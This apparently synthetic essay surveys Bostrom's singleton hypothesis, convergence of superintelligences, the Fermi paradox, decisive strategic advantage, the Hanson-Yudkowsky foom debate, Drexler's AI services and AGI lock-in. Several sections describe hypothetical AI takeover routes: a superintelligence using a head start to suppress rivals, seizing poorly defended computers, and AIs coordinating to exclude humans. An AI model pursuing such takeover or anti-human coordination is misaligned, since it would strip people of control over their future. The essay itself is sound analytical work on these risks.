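# Bostrom's singleton hypothesis, the convergence of intelligent systems, and why a superintelligence might never be seen

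## What a singleton is, and three claims that should be kept apart

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word this meaning in the late 1990s. It comes from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. His singleton hypothesis is the forecast that intelligent life that began on Earth, whether or not it stays human, will eventually come under one such agency.

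Discussions of the far future often mix this forecast with two other claims. The convergence claim is that sufficiently intelligent systems all end in the same configuration, wherever they started. The no-exploration claim is that a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds human ability in practically every intellectual task, would have little reason to travel, settle or signal, so others might never notice it. Together the three claims offer one possible explanation of why astronomers have found no other civilisation. But they need different evidence, and any one could be true while the other two are false.

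### The definition and its examples

The main text is a short note, *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), which a philosophy journal printed in 2006. Bostrom says the agency at the top would have two powers. It could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The United Nations has neither power, and no state has either over the whole world.

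The obvious example is a world government, which could be a singleton whether it was a democratic republic or a dictatorship. A friendly superintelligent machine would also qualify if no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom adds the "transcending upload", a human mind that has been copied into a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent, and that then comes to dominate the world.

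Some singletons would have no ruler. Suppose a moral code tells its followers to favour other followers. While few agents hold the code, an outsider loses little by ignoring it. Once enough agents hold it and can reliably tell who complies, outsiders are at a disadvantage, and joining is in their interest even if they don't care about the code's content. Everyone could then end up adopting it. To create a singleton, Bostrom adds, the code must also prescribe enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour at the level of world society. A universal rule against theft would presumably not do this, but a code that settled who may build which weapons and who may claim which planets might.

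The example Bostrom calls convergent evolution matters most for what follows. If all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, he would count those values, together with everyone who embraces them, as an "agency" in his broad sense. Of his examples, this one fits his definition least well, because people who want the same thing can disagree about how to get it and end up working against each other. He also doesn't explain how like-minded cultures would deal with a newcomer who rejected their values, though the power to prevent threats would seem to require some way of doing so. Shared values would probably have to be combined with shared beliefs or some means of enforcement to meet his definition.

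For Bostrom, all these arrangements share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which parties acting separately help to bring about a result that all of them would rather avoid. An arms race is the usual example. According to a glossary entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the requirement is that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent.

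A singleton can act as one agent outwardly and still contain a great deal of variety. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, whose citizens pursue conflicting aims under one set of laws, and says that the inhabitants or their elected representatives might decide what the singleton does. A machine singleton might even increase the diversity inside its domain to help achieve its goals. He warns against picturing a singleton as a giant, rigid bureaucracy that keeps expanding its own powers, since only some possible singletons would be like that.

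The "world" in the definition can extend beyond Earth. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies existed or an alien civilisation lay within reach. Bostrom allows for many singletons in one universe, provided they are too far apart for causal contact, meaning that nothing one does can affect another. Neighbouring stars are too close to qualify. Even the two ends of our Galaxy are too close, because light crosses it in roughly 100,000 years and civilisations there could eventually affect each other. A galaxy of a thousand civilisations, each with its own supreme agency, would therefore contain no singleton in the strict sense unless one of them could control all the rest. Explanations of why we see no sign of aliens tend to involve singletons around many stars, which requires a looser sense of the term that covers any agency that is supreme over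 its own civilisation and has not yet met another civilisation's.

### The hypothesis and the history of the word

The singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will (eventually) form a singleton. Bostrom calls its truth an open question but thinks it is "more likely true than not". Read literally, this commits him to a probability above one half but not to any date. His main reasons are a long historical trend towards larger units of social organisation and the chance that one agency gains a decisive lead in technology.

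Bostrom is making a forecast, not a recommendation. He thinks a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and his main worry is that a bad one would have no neighbours to help correct its mistakes. When a state today adopts a ruinous economic system, its competitors overtake it, some of its people leave, and more successful societies supply a model for reform.

In a footnote to the note, Bostrom describes it as a write-up of informal remarks that he published in 2002. He doesn't say where, but he probably means the appendix to *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), a long article on threats to humanity's future. The appendix arrives at the singleton through an argument about evolution. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve far faster than humans. Those that spent some of their resources on "hobbies", activities that they value but that produce nothing, would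 lose ground to those that did not, and much of what humans care about could disappear. A society could tax its non-hobbyists to protect the rest, but societies without such a tax would then outcompete it. Bostrom argues that only an order with one independent agent at the top, which he calls a singleton, could keep the policy in place. But a singleton might itself be a catastrophe, since the same article lists a stable, repressive world regime and a takeover by a single upload among the disasters that could ruin humanity's prospects.

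The word appears even earlier in Bostrom (1998), *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, a mailing-list post of 8 September. He describes a singleton as "a power which does not face any external competition" and is constrained only by physical nature and its own standards. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on superintelligence, who had credited him with the idea of a "noncompetitive ecology". Bostrom replied that this phrase could mislead, because a singleton could choose to have a fiercely competitive ecology inside itself.

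The singleton *thesis*, as he then called it, was stronger than the later hypothesis. It claimed that a permanent singleton would form "in the non-distant future". By 2005 he had dropped the date and wrote only that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable. His definition became stricter over the same years. The September 1998 version mentions only external competition, while the later one also requires the power to prevent internal threats.

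In between, on 22 November 1998, Bostrom (1998) told the list that he was still looking for a really good definition. He did say that a singleton need not have a single mind, and that the concept had more to do with global efficiency. The economist Robin Hanson had modelled a Darwinian race to colonise space in which the competitors burn up the resources they are racing for, and Bostrom thought such waste was incompatible with the singleton hypothesis. He left open what a singleton would be efficient *for*. It could adopt any of a large number of goals, such as letting humans and their successors pursue their own goals without coercion.

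A correspondent objected that "noncoercive" and "government" sound odd together. In *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom replied with the example of a population of uploads. Without dictating what the uploads want, the singleton could arrange their surroundings so that they were physically unable to harm or steal from one another, or to forcibly stop others from forming voluntary communities.

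### Where the three claims come apart

If a singleton could have almost any goal, the singleton hypothesis gives no support to the idea that all intelligent systems end up alike. That idea has several versions, depending on what is supposed to converge. The first is about design, meaning how the systems are built, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued for convergence of that kind. The second is about beliefs, where some agreement seems likely, since physicists on different planets should arrive at the same mass for the proton. The third is about means, the things an agent does because they help with whatever else it wants. The fourth is about final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. Convergence in beliefs is no reason to expect convergence in final goals.

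Bostrom does not say that intelligence converges on one optimum. In the 2005 note, shared values are one way a singleton might form, and he introduces them with an "if". He had looked at convergence more closely in an earlier essay, *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997), which does not use the word "singleton". In it he tells a story he admits is somewhat ludicrous. In every civilisation like ours, one of two religions, A or B, appears with roughly equal probability. Whichever appears inspires such zeal and cohesion that it comes to dominate its planet, with help from drugs and implanted electrodes. It then converts as much of the cosmos as it can into whatever it values most, perhaps giant centrifuges spinning trillions of inscriptions in praise of its god.

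Bostrom used the story to show that civilisations might follow a small number of diverging tracks. It also illustrates why the three claims are separate. Every civilisation in it ends under one dominant power, much as the singleton hypothesis predicts. But their final goals do not converge, since some worship A and others B, and they expand as far as they can, contrary to the no-exploration claim.

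Intelligent systems could also converge without forming a singleton. In Hanson's race, as Bostrom summarises it, selection favours replicators that spend all their resources on sending out further colonising probes. Competition makes the survivors more alike, certainly in their means and perhaps in their design, but they remain competitors. Even identical final goals might not unite them if each one's goal were to spread its own copies. The argument from likeness to a single agency is strongest when the agents want the same state of the world, which is the case Bostrom had in mind when he listed shared values.

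The no-exploration claim does not follow from the existence of a singleton. Neither of the two powers in the definition confines a singleton to one planet. It could forbid a wasteful race for the stars and then settle them at its own pace. Bostrom writes that a machine singleton might make its presence "virtually undetectable in the day-to-day dealings of its inhabitants", by which he means that it would guarantee security in the background while people go about their lives. This has no bearing on what an astronomer a thousand light-years away would find, since a machine that its own inhabitants never noticed could still be covering half a galaxy with solar collectors.

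### The Fermi question and four ways of being noticed

The astronomer's side of the matter goes back to a question that tradition credits to the physicist Enrico Fermi: where are they? The Galaxy is old enough for a single civilisation to have crossed it many times over, and we see no sign that any has. Bostrom turned the puzzle into an argument with four assumptions:

1. Where simple life gets started, it has a fair chance of leading in time to a species with the technological ability of present-day humanity.
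2. A civilisation that gets this far and prospers for a few hundred years more will probably learn to build self-replicating probes.
3. It will then be able to colonise space cheaply, spreading outwards at perhaps a tenth of the speed of light, and there is a significant probability that it will choose to.
4. If such a wave of colonisation had crossed the Earth's path, we would have noticed.

To these he added the premise that life starts easily. He was writing soon after NASA scientists had reported possible traces of life in a Martian meteorite, a finding already in dispute when he revised the essay. He reasoned that if life had begun independently on two planets of one solar system, it must have begun on a great many others. All four assumptions together would then imply that we should almost certainly have seen other intelligent life. We have not, so at least one assumption would have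 to be false.

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds at its destination. It is also called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked on the theory of self-reproducing machines. Such probes reduce the resources a civilisation needs for colonisation, because it has to build only the first one. If every probe makes two copies that fly on and do the same, the thirty-fourth generation numbers about 17 billion, more than the ten billion habitable planets in Bostrom's estimate for the Galaxy. Crossing the Galaxy, which is more than ten billion years old, takes around a million years of flight at a tenth of the speed of light, plus the stops for copying.

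Bostrom split the assumption about colonisation into two parts. He thought it hardly open to doubt that a civilisation with such probes *could* colonise with few resources, but harder to assess whether it *would*. The no-exploration claim belongs to the second part, because it is the claim that a civilisation would have no motive to colonise even if it were able to.

A civilisation with no interest in travel could still be visible, because sending probes and settling other planets are only two of at least four ways in which others might notice it. An observer might find a probe, working or dead, in their own planetary system. Settlement leaves larger marks. Bostrom supposed that colonisers with mature nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom, might turn an entire planet into a giant computer. A civilisation can also send radio or laser signals without leaving home, and outsiders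 might detect signals that were never meant for them. Waste heat is the hardest to avoid. The energy a machine uses ends up as heat, so a civilisation that ran on a large share of its star's light would have to radiate about the same amount of energy, mostly in the infrared. All four produce what astronomers call a technosignature, which is any observable trace of technology.

A superintelligence that stayed at home would leave no probes or settled worlds for others to find, and it might also keep silent. But it could still glow in the infrared if its plans required enough energy. A civilisation could also spread widely and hide. Bostrom thought that colonisers who tried to escape our notice might well succeed, either by interfering with our view of distant regions or by not altering the cosmos in ways that present-day technology could detect, though he did not think it especially likely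 that such colonisers exist.

### How the claims could together explain an empty-looking sky

The combined explanation is that in every technological civilisation, one agency comes to hold supreme power. Each agency is superintelligent or follows the advice of a superintelligence, and superintelligences converge closely enough in their goals or beliefs to adopt the same policy on expansion. The policy is to stay at home, send no signals and use too little energy to be visible from afar. Nobody in these civilisations can depart from it, because the agency in charge can stop them.

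The explanation needs both a supreme agency within each civilisation and convergence among those agencies, because one dissenting faction with one probe, or one civilisation with different preferences, is enough to fill the Galaxy. The agencies must also converge on something other than expansion, or the sky should be crowded. This extends Bostrom's hypothesis far beyond life from Earth, for which he proposed it, to every civilisation that achieves space travel.

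In his 1997 essay, Bostrom acknowledged that among several billion civilisations, it would be extraordinary if not one of them, or even one nation within one of them, ever felt inclined to launch a self-replicating probe. He then described how this might happen, and called the idea the strong convergence hypothesis. If there is a sound reason against indiscriminate colonisation, every superintelligence might discover it and then prevent colonisation, either by holding power itself or by explaining the reason so clearly that any government would accept it. A superintelligence that arose after the first launch might still design faster ships, overtake the colonisers, and either destroy them or convert them into colonisers that stay out of sight.

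This version does not need the full chain. Persuasion can replace a supreme agency, and the superintelligences need to agree on only one point, so they could differ in design and in most of their final goals. Bostrom thought the idea less implausible than it first seems, but he granted that it rests on several problematic presuppositions. One is that there is a sound reason against colonising, and he did not commit to a particular one.

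## Whether one agency will come to dominate

If civilisations stay silent because a single agency holds each of them back, such agencies must form almost everywhere, but we can examine only our own civilisation for signs of one. Bostrom offers four considerations on whether intelligent life from Earth will end up under such an agency, which he calls a singleton. Political units have grown throughout history. Some coordination problems may be solvable only by a singleton, which may lead people to support one. A technological breakthrough could give one agency a large enough lead to stop all rivals from catching up. A singleton, once formed, might also last forever.

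### The growth of political units

Bostrom traces a historical trend in social organisation from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to multinational organisations, regional alliances and bodies of international governance. He cites Robert Wright's book *Nonzero* for the trend and says that extrapolating it points to a singleton.

The extrapolation is weak because it rests on the history of one planet and because the latest items on the list differ in kind from the earlier ones. A city-state absorbed by a kingdom usually lost its army, whereas France has kept its army as a member of the European Union. Regional alliances and international bodies add layers above the state without taking over its final authority, so the trend could continue for a long time without producing an agency with a singleton's two powers. The number of independent states also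 has not fallen steadily. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because empires broke up.

Another problem is that many states grew by conquering their neighbours or joining forces against them, whereas a world uniting into a single state would have no outside enemy to drive the final step. Bostrom answers that disasters can drive it instead. The League of Nations and the United Nations both grew directly out of world wars, and he thinks a war fought with weapons of mass destruction could speed up political integration again. But the two world wars killed tens of millions of people without persuading the great powers to give up their armies.

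The argument is stronger if it rests on what has kept political units small, and one such limit is knowledge. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because the knowledge it requires is scattered among millions of people. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, suggest that powerful AI could weaken this limit by recording local know-how that previously existed only in people's heads and by helping central decision-makers process far more information. Both would make central control more attractive. But the same tools could help small organisations. An online marketplace already gives a one-person shop the logistics of a large retailer, while the shopkeeper still decides what to sell. The paper's result also concerns who should hold decision rights in an economy, and it does not show whether any government could acquire those rights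 over the whole world.

Bostrom suggests that better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, faster communication and AI might help a singleton to form. He also suggests that cryptography might hinder it, at least if the singleton relied on strong central control.

### The need to coordinate

By the second route, support for a singleton could build gradually, without a conqueror, if enough people come to see that only a singleton can solve certain problems. Bostrom gave this idea a few sentences in 2005 and developed it much further in a journal article, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). There he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

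Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not keep the method secret for long, because other physicists would discover it, and they could not collect all the glass and metal in the world. Even if nearly everyone wanted to live in peace, the few who did not could cause mass destruction.

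The hypothesis itself is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He sets the bar for devastation at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

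- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom doubts that anyone could change human motives enough to matter, which leaves policing individuals and restraining states. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, extremely effective policing would be needed. A different kind of black ball, which he calls "safe first strike", would give states a strong incentive to attack before their rivals did. Domestic policing would not solve that problem because the danger comes from governments, so some authority would have to be able to restrain them. Some technologies would require both remedies. If one person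 could use a biological weapon to kill billions, for instance, a single state that refused to monitor its citizens would put everyone else at risk.

He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software monitors the recordings, and officers step in when it flags something. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. It would also address the point about cryptography in his earlier note, because a government that can film every keyboard and screen doesn't need to break anyone's codes.

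This gives the singleton hypothesis only limited support. Bostrom calls the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, a vulnerable world might be devastated because it fails to do what is needed to protect itself. His best evidence on this point counts against the route he describes. During the Cold War both superpowers accepted that nuclear weapons might annihilate them, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. He adds that once a danger becomes obvious, there could be only days or hours left to act, while treaties take years.

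The argument is stronger when it is limited to civilisations that survive. If dangerous technologies keep arriving and only well-coordinated civilisations live through them, most civilisations that last a very long time will be well coordinated, however many others failed. Devastation in Bostrom's sense also falls short of extinction, so the survivors might rebuild and get another chance.

Even so, the remedy might be less than a singleton. Bostrom says his argument supports a capacity to resolve only the highest-stakes problems, and that it need not make states cooperate on many other issues. An inspectorate with the power to stop biological weapons programmes would be supreme in that field, but states might keep control of taxes and territory. He also accepts that, for the purposes of this argument, a single superpower able to impose order in an emergency would do as well as an international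 institution. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply on his blog, doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance. If he is right, this pressure towards a singleton is much weaker.

### How a lead becomes decisive

In Bostrom's third route, an agency makes a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology and, without needing anyone's agreement, uses its superiority to keep everyone else behind, especially in the technologies that matter for its security.

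This became the central route in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). There he defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Whether the leading project gets one depends largely on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If that takes decades, rivals will have time to copy the leader's methods, and several projects will probably reach superintelligence at about the same time. If it takes days, the leader may finish before anyone else has started. Between these extremes, according to a reader's 2020 summary of the book, a machine that became strongly superintelligent months before any other might still have time to deal with its potential rivals and establish a singleton.

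An agency might hold a decisive lead and decline to use it. From 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, the United States was the only nuclear power, and it did not try to use that position to establish a world government. It had few bombs at first, though, so one can dispute how decisive the lead was. Bostrom replies in the book that human organisations are cautious, uncertain and internally divided, and that a machine might have none of these reasons to hold back.

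Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put dates on a more recent version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays that extrapolated trends in computing power, spending and algorithms. According to the EA Forum post *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected AI able to do any remote job by about 2027 and vastly superhuman systems about a year later. He argued that these systems would give their owner a decisive military advantage by speeding up all of science and technology. He also warned that if someone else stole the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the theft could wipe out the American lead and would make American efforts at AI safety mostly irrelevant.

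### What a lead of seven weeks is worth

The faster progress is, the further ahead a given head start puts the leader. Suppose that a leader's capability doubles every *d* weeks and that a rival follows the same path *L* weeks later. After *t* weeks the leader's capability has doubled *t/d* times and the rival's (*t* − *L*)/*d* times, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L/d*).

| Time to double | Lead of 7 weeks | Lead of 26 weeks |
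|---|---|---|
| 17 weeks | 1.3 times | 2.9 times |
| 4 weeks | 3.4 times | 91 times |
| 1 week | 128 times | 67 million times |

With a doubling about every four months, a seven-week lead puts the leader ahead by a third, which a rival could offset with more computers or better staff. With a doubling every week, the same lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 128. A lead that looks harmless today could therefore become decisive without getting any longer if progress sped up sharply. Many people expect such a speed-up from recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its own ability to improve itself.

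A 128-fold lead in some measure of capability is not the same as a 128-fold lead in military or economic power. If growth stops at some physical or practical ceiling, the rival reaches it seven weeks after the leader and closes the gap, unless the leader has interfered by then. The formula also assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. If the leader's discoveries leak after *m* weeks and the rival can use them at once, the lead cannot exceed a factor of 2^(*m/d*), however early the leader began.

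How long a model stays at the top of public rankings is also a poor measure of *L*, because rankings show only the order of the competitors, and a decisive lead depends on how far ahead the leader is. If a new model takes first place every seven weeks, the previous leader might have been a day behind or a year behind in its private work, and the rankings would look the same. Two companies could trade first place every month while both were far ahead of everyone else, and one company could stay on top for a year with a rival always a week behind.

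The delay before an openly available model matches the best closed one is a better guide, because it estimates how long an advantage takes to spread to anyone with enough hardware. It is still incomplete, because developers can hold back their strongest systems, and a system improving itself in secret would not appear in the comparison. The delay may also change. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, observes that closed models face increasing restrictions and that the United States leads at the frontier but is falling behind on models with open weights. It concludes that such trends are a bad sign for a more decentralised future.

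### Whether innovations leak

The best-known dispute over the decisive lead took place in late 2008 between Hanson and Yudkowsky, who then shared a blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects their posts and comments. "Foom" was their word for a sudden rise in one system's ability. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", as quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions on LessWrong. He meant that the increase would take weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and would happen in one AI, leaving the rest of the world behind.

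Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to believe such a business plan, then described the person who had come closest to trying it, Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before almost anyone else had them. But the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and by the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding. Hanson attributed this to the thousands of small insights that useful tools depend on, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

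Yudkowsky answered that the human brain was a better comparison than Engelbart's laboratory. Human brains are similar to chimpanzee brains and only about four times as large, yet humans took over the planet. Engelbart's tools helped his team work, but they did not redesign their minds. An AI that improved its own design would become better at making the next improvement, and Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's case lacked this loop.

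Hanson then listed the factors that determine how far the best competitor in a race pulls ahead of the others. A lead tends to grow when earlier wins make later wins easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to shrink when competitors need one another's products, use common standards, own shares in one another or can learn from one another's work. He thought history showed information leaks becoming more important. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, while the transitions to farming and industry were less lopsided, mainly, he argued, because information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky accepted these factors and added others, including whether one party's having something stops others from using it. Two companies can both use a good design, but an AI that took over the internet's poorly defended computers could keep other AIs off them.

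They disagreed less about speed than one might expect. Hanson thought past changes in the world economy's growth made it reasonable to watch for another within the century, and he guessed that the economy might then double in anywhere from a week to a month. At the weekly rate, a project with a seven-week lead and perfect secrecy would be ahead by the factor of 128 calculated above. His case against a single winner therefore rests almost entirely on leaks and shared growth. If everyone buys improvements from everyone else, the whole economy can double every week without any one project getting far ahead of the others.

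Hanson called this question "locality" and thought it depended on the relative importance of architecture, the basic design of a mind, and content, the many smaller things it knows and can do. If AIs improve mainly by gaining content, and many developers trade it in a common format, the whole field grows quickly and nobody gets far ahead. If most of the improvement comes from a few deep insights into architecture, one team could find them first. Hanson supposed that there were twenty such insights and that each doubled a system's effectiveness. Together they would multiply it by about a million, which he still considered far too little. He thought a system would need about ten billion times one person's capacity, or some 33 doublings, to take over a world of roughly ten billion people.

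Yudkowsky thought that intelligence was mostly a matter of architecture, and that human thinking had so many visible flaws that just correcting them could speed up science at least a thousandfold. Hanson disagreed, replying that noticing a flaw in something doesn't mean knowing how to build it, just as he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

AI's development since then has supported Hanson on one point and weakened his case on another. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, much as he expected when he said that an AI would need to inherit large parts of what humans know. One reader who commented on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argued that Yudkowsky had underrated computing power and greatly overrated clever algorithms. That makes it less likely that a small team with a brilliant idea will leave everyone behind. But computing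 power is harder for rivals to copy than a published idea, because they have to build and power data centres. *All Watched Over* makes a related point: greater intelligence has so far required more computing power, data and energy, so AI systems and their data centres are growing. If anyone gets a decisive lead this way, it will probably be a very large company or a state, and the construction would be hard for others to overlook.

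If others notice a project's lead in time, they may act to end it. Yudkowsky said that his argument would still hold if the AI's rise took two years instead of a week. Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

Yudkowsky also argued that shared growth might not prevent a singleton. Perhaps no AI would get far ahead of the others, but the AIs as a group could still get far ahead of humans. He said they could then easily coordinate to exclude the slow, defenceless humans from the system. Hanson thought they would refrain, because the laws that protect humans would also keep the peace among AIs, so attacking those laws would endanger the attackers. Even if Yudkowsky is right, AIs that coordinate once against humans are not yet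 a single agency, because they could still fight each other over what they gain.

### Many services instead of one agent

In the 2005 note, Bostrom cited *Engines of Creation*, a book by the engineer Eric Drexler, to support the idea that a breakthrough could give one agency a decisive lead. Drexler later came to picture such a breakthrough differently. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a long report on AI, starts from how researchers produce AI, through a series of tasks such as designing, training and testing systems. As AI takes over more of these tasks, the process speeds up and produces better AI for the same tasks. The improvement takes place across a distributed system of research and development, without any machine having to rewrite itself.

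In Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services, different systems do different jobs. One translates, another designs engines, and another develops new services when customers ask for them. Together, the services could eventually do everything a superintelligence could do, without being a single agent with plans for the world. Agents would still exist, but as one class of product among others. By the time someone built a strongly self-modifying agent, superintelligent services of every kind would already exist, presumably including services for detecting and resisting it, so the agent would have a head start only over other agents.

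Drexler denies that a collection of capable systems must behave as one agent. Even if each system pursues its own goal consistently, the collection need not have any goal. He thinks developers could prevent collusion among systems fairly easily, and that competing systems could check one another's work. He is responding directly to Yudkowsky's worry about AIs that coordinate against everyone else.

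One objection is that people will want agents even when services are available. A company may be content with a service that writes its contracts, but an investor might prefer a machine that makes money in any way it finds, with little supervision. Whoever owns such a machine has a reason to give it more freedom than competitors give theirs. Drexler says competition gives people little incentive to hand over strategic decisions, since they can take a machine's advice and still decide for themselves. But that may hold only while people can decide fast enough to keep up.

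Ownership is a more serious problem for using Drexler's model against the singleton hypothesis, because one owner could control many AI services that share no goal. If one government controlled the data centres and could cut off everyone else, it would have a decisive lead even though none of its machines was an agent in the relevant sense. Drexler warns that AI services could empower bad actors. His model makes it less likely that a machine will seize power by itself, but it is much less informative about whether a human organisation will use the machines to do so.

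Drexler returned to the report four years later, after language models had become widely known. He wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence: LLMs + 4 years* that his abstract model of how AI is developed and organised fitted reality quite well, although the technology was very different from anything he had anticipated.

### Whether a singleton would last

The singleton hypothesis would be true even if the singleton collapsed a year after it formed. But to explain why we see no signs of other civilisations, a singleton would have to be in place for most of a civilisation's later history.

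Suppose a singleton has a 1 per cent chance of forming in any century without one. The chance that at least one forms within 10,000 years is then about 63 per cent. If an existing singleton also has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each century, the world will in the long run spend only half its time under one. If the chance of collapse is 0.01 per cent instead, the share rises to 99 per cent. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why Bostrom's remark about stability matters so much, since even a rare event can dominate the long run if it is almost impossible to reverse.

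The model leaves out other events that are hard to reverse. Extinction would end the process, and so might the spread of independent colonies beyond any government's reach. If the chance per century were 1 per cent for a singleton and 2 per cent for one of those alternatives, a singleton would form first in about a third of cases.

A singleton might last, though every empire so far has fallen, because by definition it has no rivals. It would still have subjects, successors and officials who might betray it, but Bostrom suggests that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies could let it prevent internal challenges from arising. Yudkowsky describes a similar permanence in machines in the debate with Hanson. An AI that improves itself carelessly may alter its own goals, but he argues that once it can guarantee the results of its changes, its values freeze permanently.

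Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the fullest case that a dominant agency could last in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would make it technically feasible for its owners to preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values without error, since computers can store many copies of a file and correct any that become corrupted. The owners could also build institutions out of AI systems that would competently pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. A regime run by AI systems could restore its officials from a stored copy, so it would not have to hand power every few decades to a new generation that may want something else, as a human dictatorship does.

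In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes related ways that near-term decisions could have lasting effects. For example, rulers might stop dying, and those in power could choose the values of the beings who come after them.

These arguments concern what would be possible, and they leave two gaps. A founding group would have to want permanence and agree on what to preserve, while many people would presumably prefer a regime whose values can change. The institution would also have to apply its written values to situations that its founders never imagined. Two identical copies of an official, posted to different places for a thousand years, might read the same text differently. Careful design could reduce that risk, but nobody has run an institution of this kind for even a year, and holding one together across interstellar distances would be harder still.

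### Advantages and dangers

Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve. These include the wasteful race to colonise space, the loss of "hobbies" to evolutionary competition, and arms races, which are expensive even when they never lead to war.

Bostrom argues that a remaining, less obvious advantage of a singleton created before the breakthrough to superintelligence is that it might share the benefits more fairly. Otherwise, a state or small group that gained superintelligence first might take enormous resources for itself and harm everyone else, and it could well become a singleton. On this view, the choice may be between an early singleton that many people helped to design and a late one that belongs to whoever gained superintelligence first.

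The greatest danger is still that the singleton turns out bad, with no outside power to correct it. In the 2019 article, Bostrom describes how this could happen to a government that began well. The government might be captured by a harmful ideology or special interest and then forbid the experiments that would reveal a better way. Constant surveillance could make people conventional and timid long before that. A world government would also be more remote from its citizens than any national one, and some of them might never accept it as legitimate.

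A singleton could also add a layer of bureaucracy that wastes more than coordination saves. Trying to create one could start a war, especially if one nation tried to impose it by force on others that were still strong. Bostrom adds that trying to prevent a singleton could be dangerous too, and that if the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, "enlightened resistance" might make one less likely to form.

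Bostrom proposes some safeguards. A good singleton could maintain a variety of societies, so that some would flourish where others failed. A surveillance system could require permission from several independent parties before anyone used it, and could release only the information needed for a particular decision. But an agency that nobody can challenge could also withdraw these safeguards, unless its founders had found a way to bind it permanently, which would make their mistakes permanent too.

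## The case that growing intelligence ends in one optimal design

Even if every civilisation formed a lasting singleton, some singletons would presumably want to expand, so a silent sky would still need explaining. For convergence to explain it, singletons that have never met must have some reason to end up alike. Yampolskiy (2015) offers the most ambitious reason in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. He proposes that all systems that improve themselves towards superintelligence will arrive at the same software architecture, whatever their starting design. This would be convergence in design, whereas two other arguments concern convergence in final goals, one based on moral truth and the other on natural selection.

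### How self-improving systems might meet

Unlike a program that merely tunes its own settings, one that undergoes recursive self-improvement may replace most of its original code over many generations. Yampolskiy wrote that nobody had yet built such a program and that its very possibility remained unproven. If such programs do appear, his argument runs as follows:

1. Intelligence has an upper limit.
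2. Several self-improving systems reach it, probably by different routes.
3. Each then tries to become faster by making its source code as short as possible.
4. All of them end up with the smallest program that has this level of ability, which is the same program.

He adds that a clever enough system might skip the intermediate steps and deduce the final design from basic physics and the theory of program length.

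There are some grounds for expecting intelligence to reach a limit. Physics restricts how fast a given amount of matter can compute and how quickly its parts can communicate. Some problems also have a best possible answer. Researchers have solved checkers, for instance, and no further intelligence could improve on perfect play. There are also problems that no program can solve.

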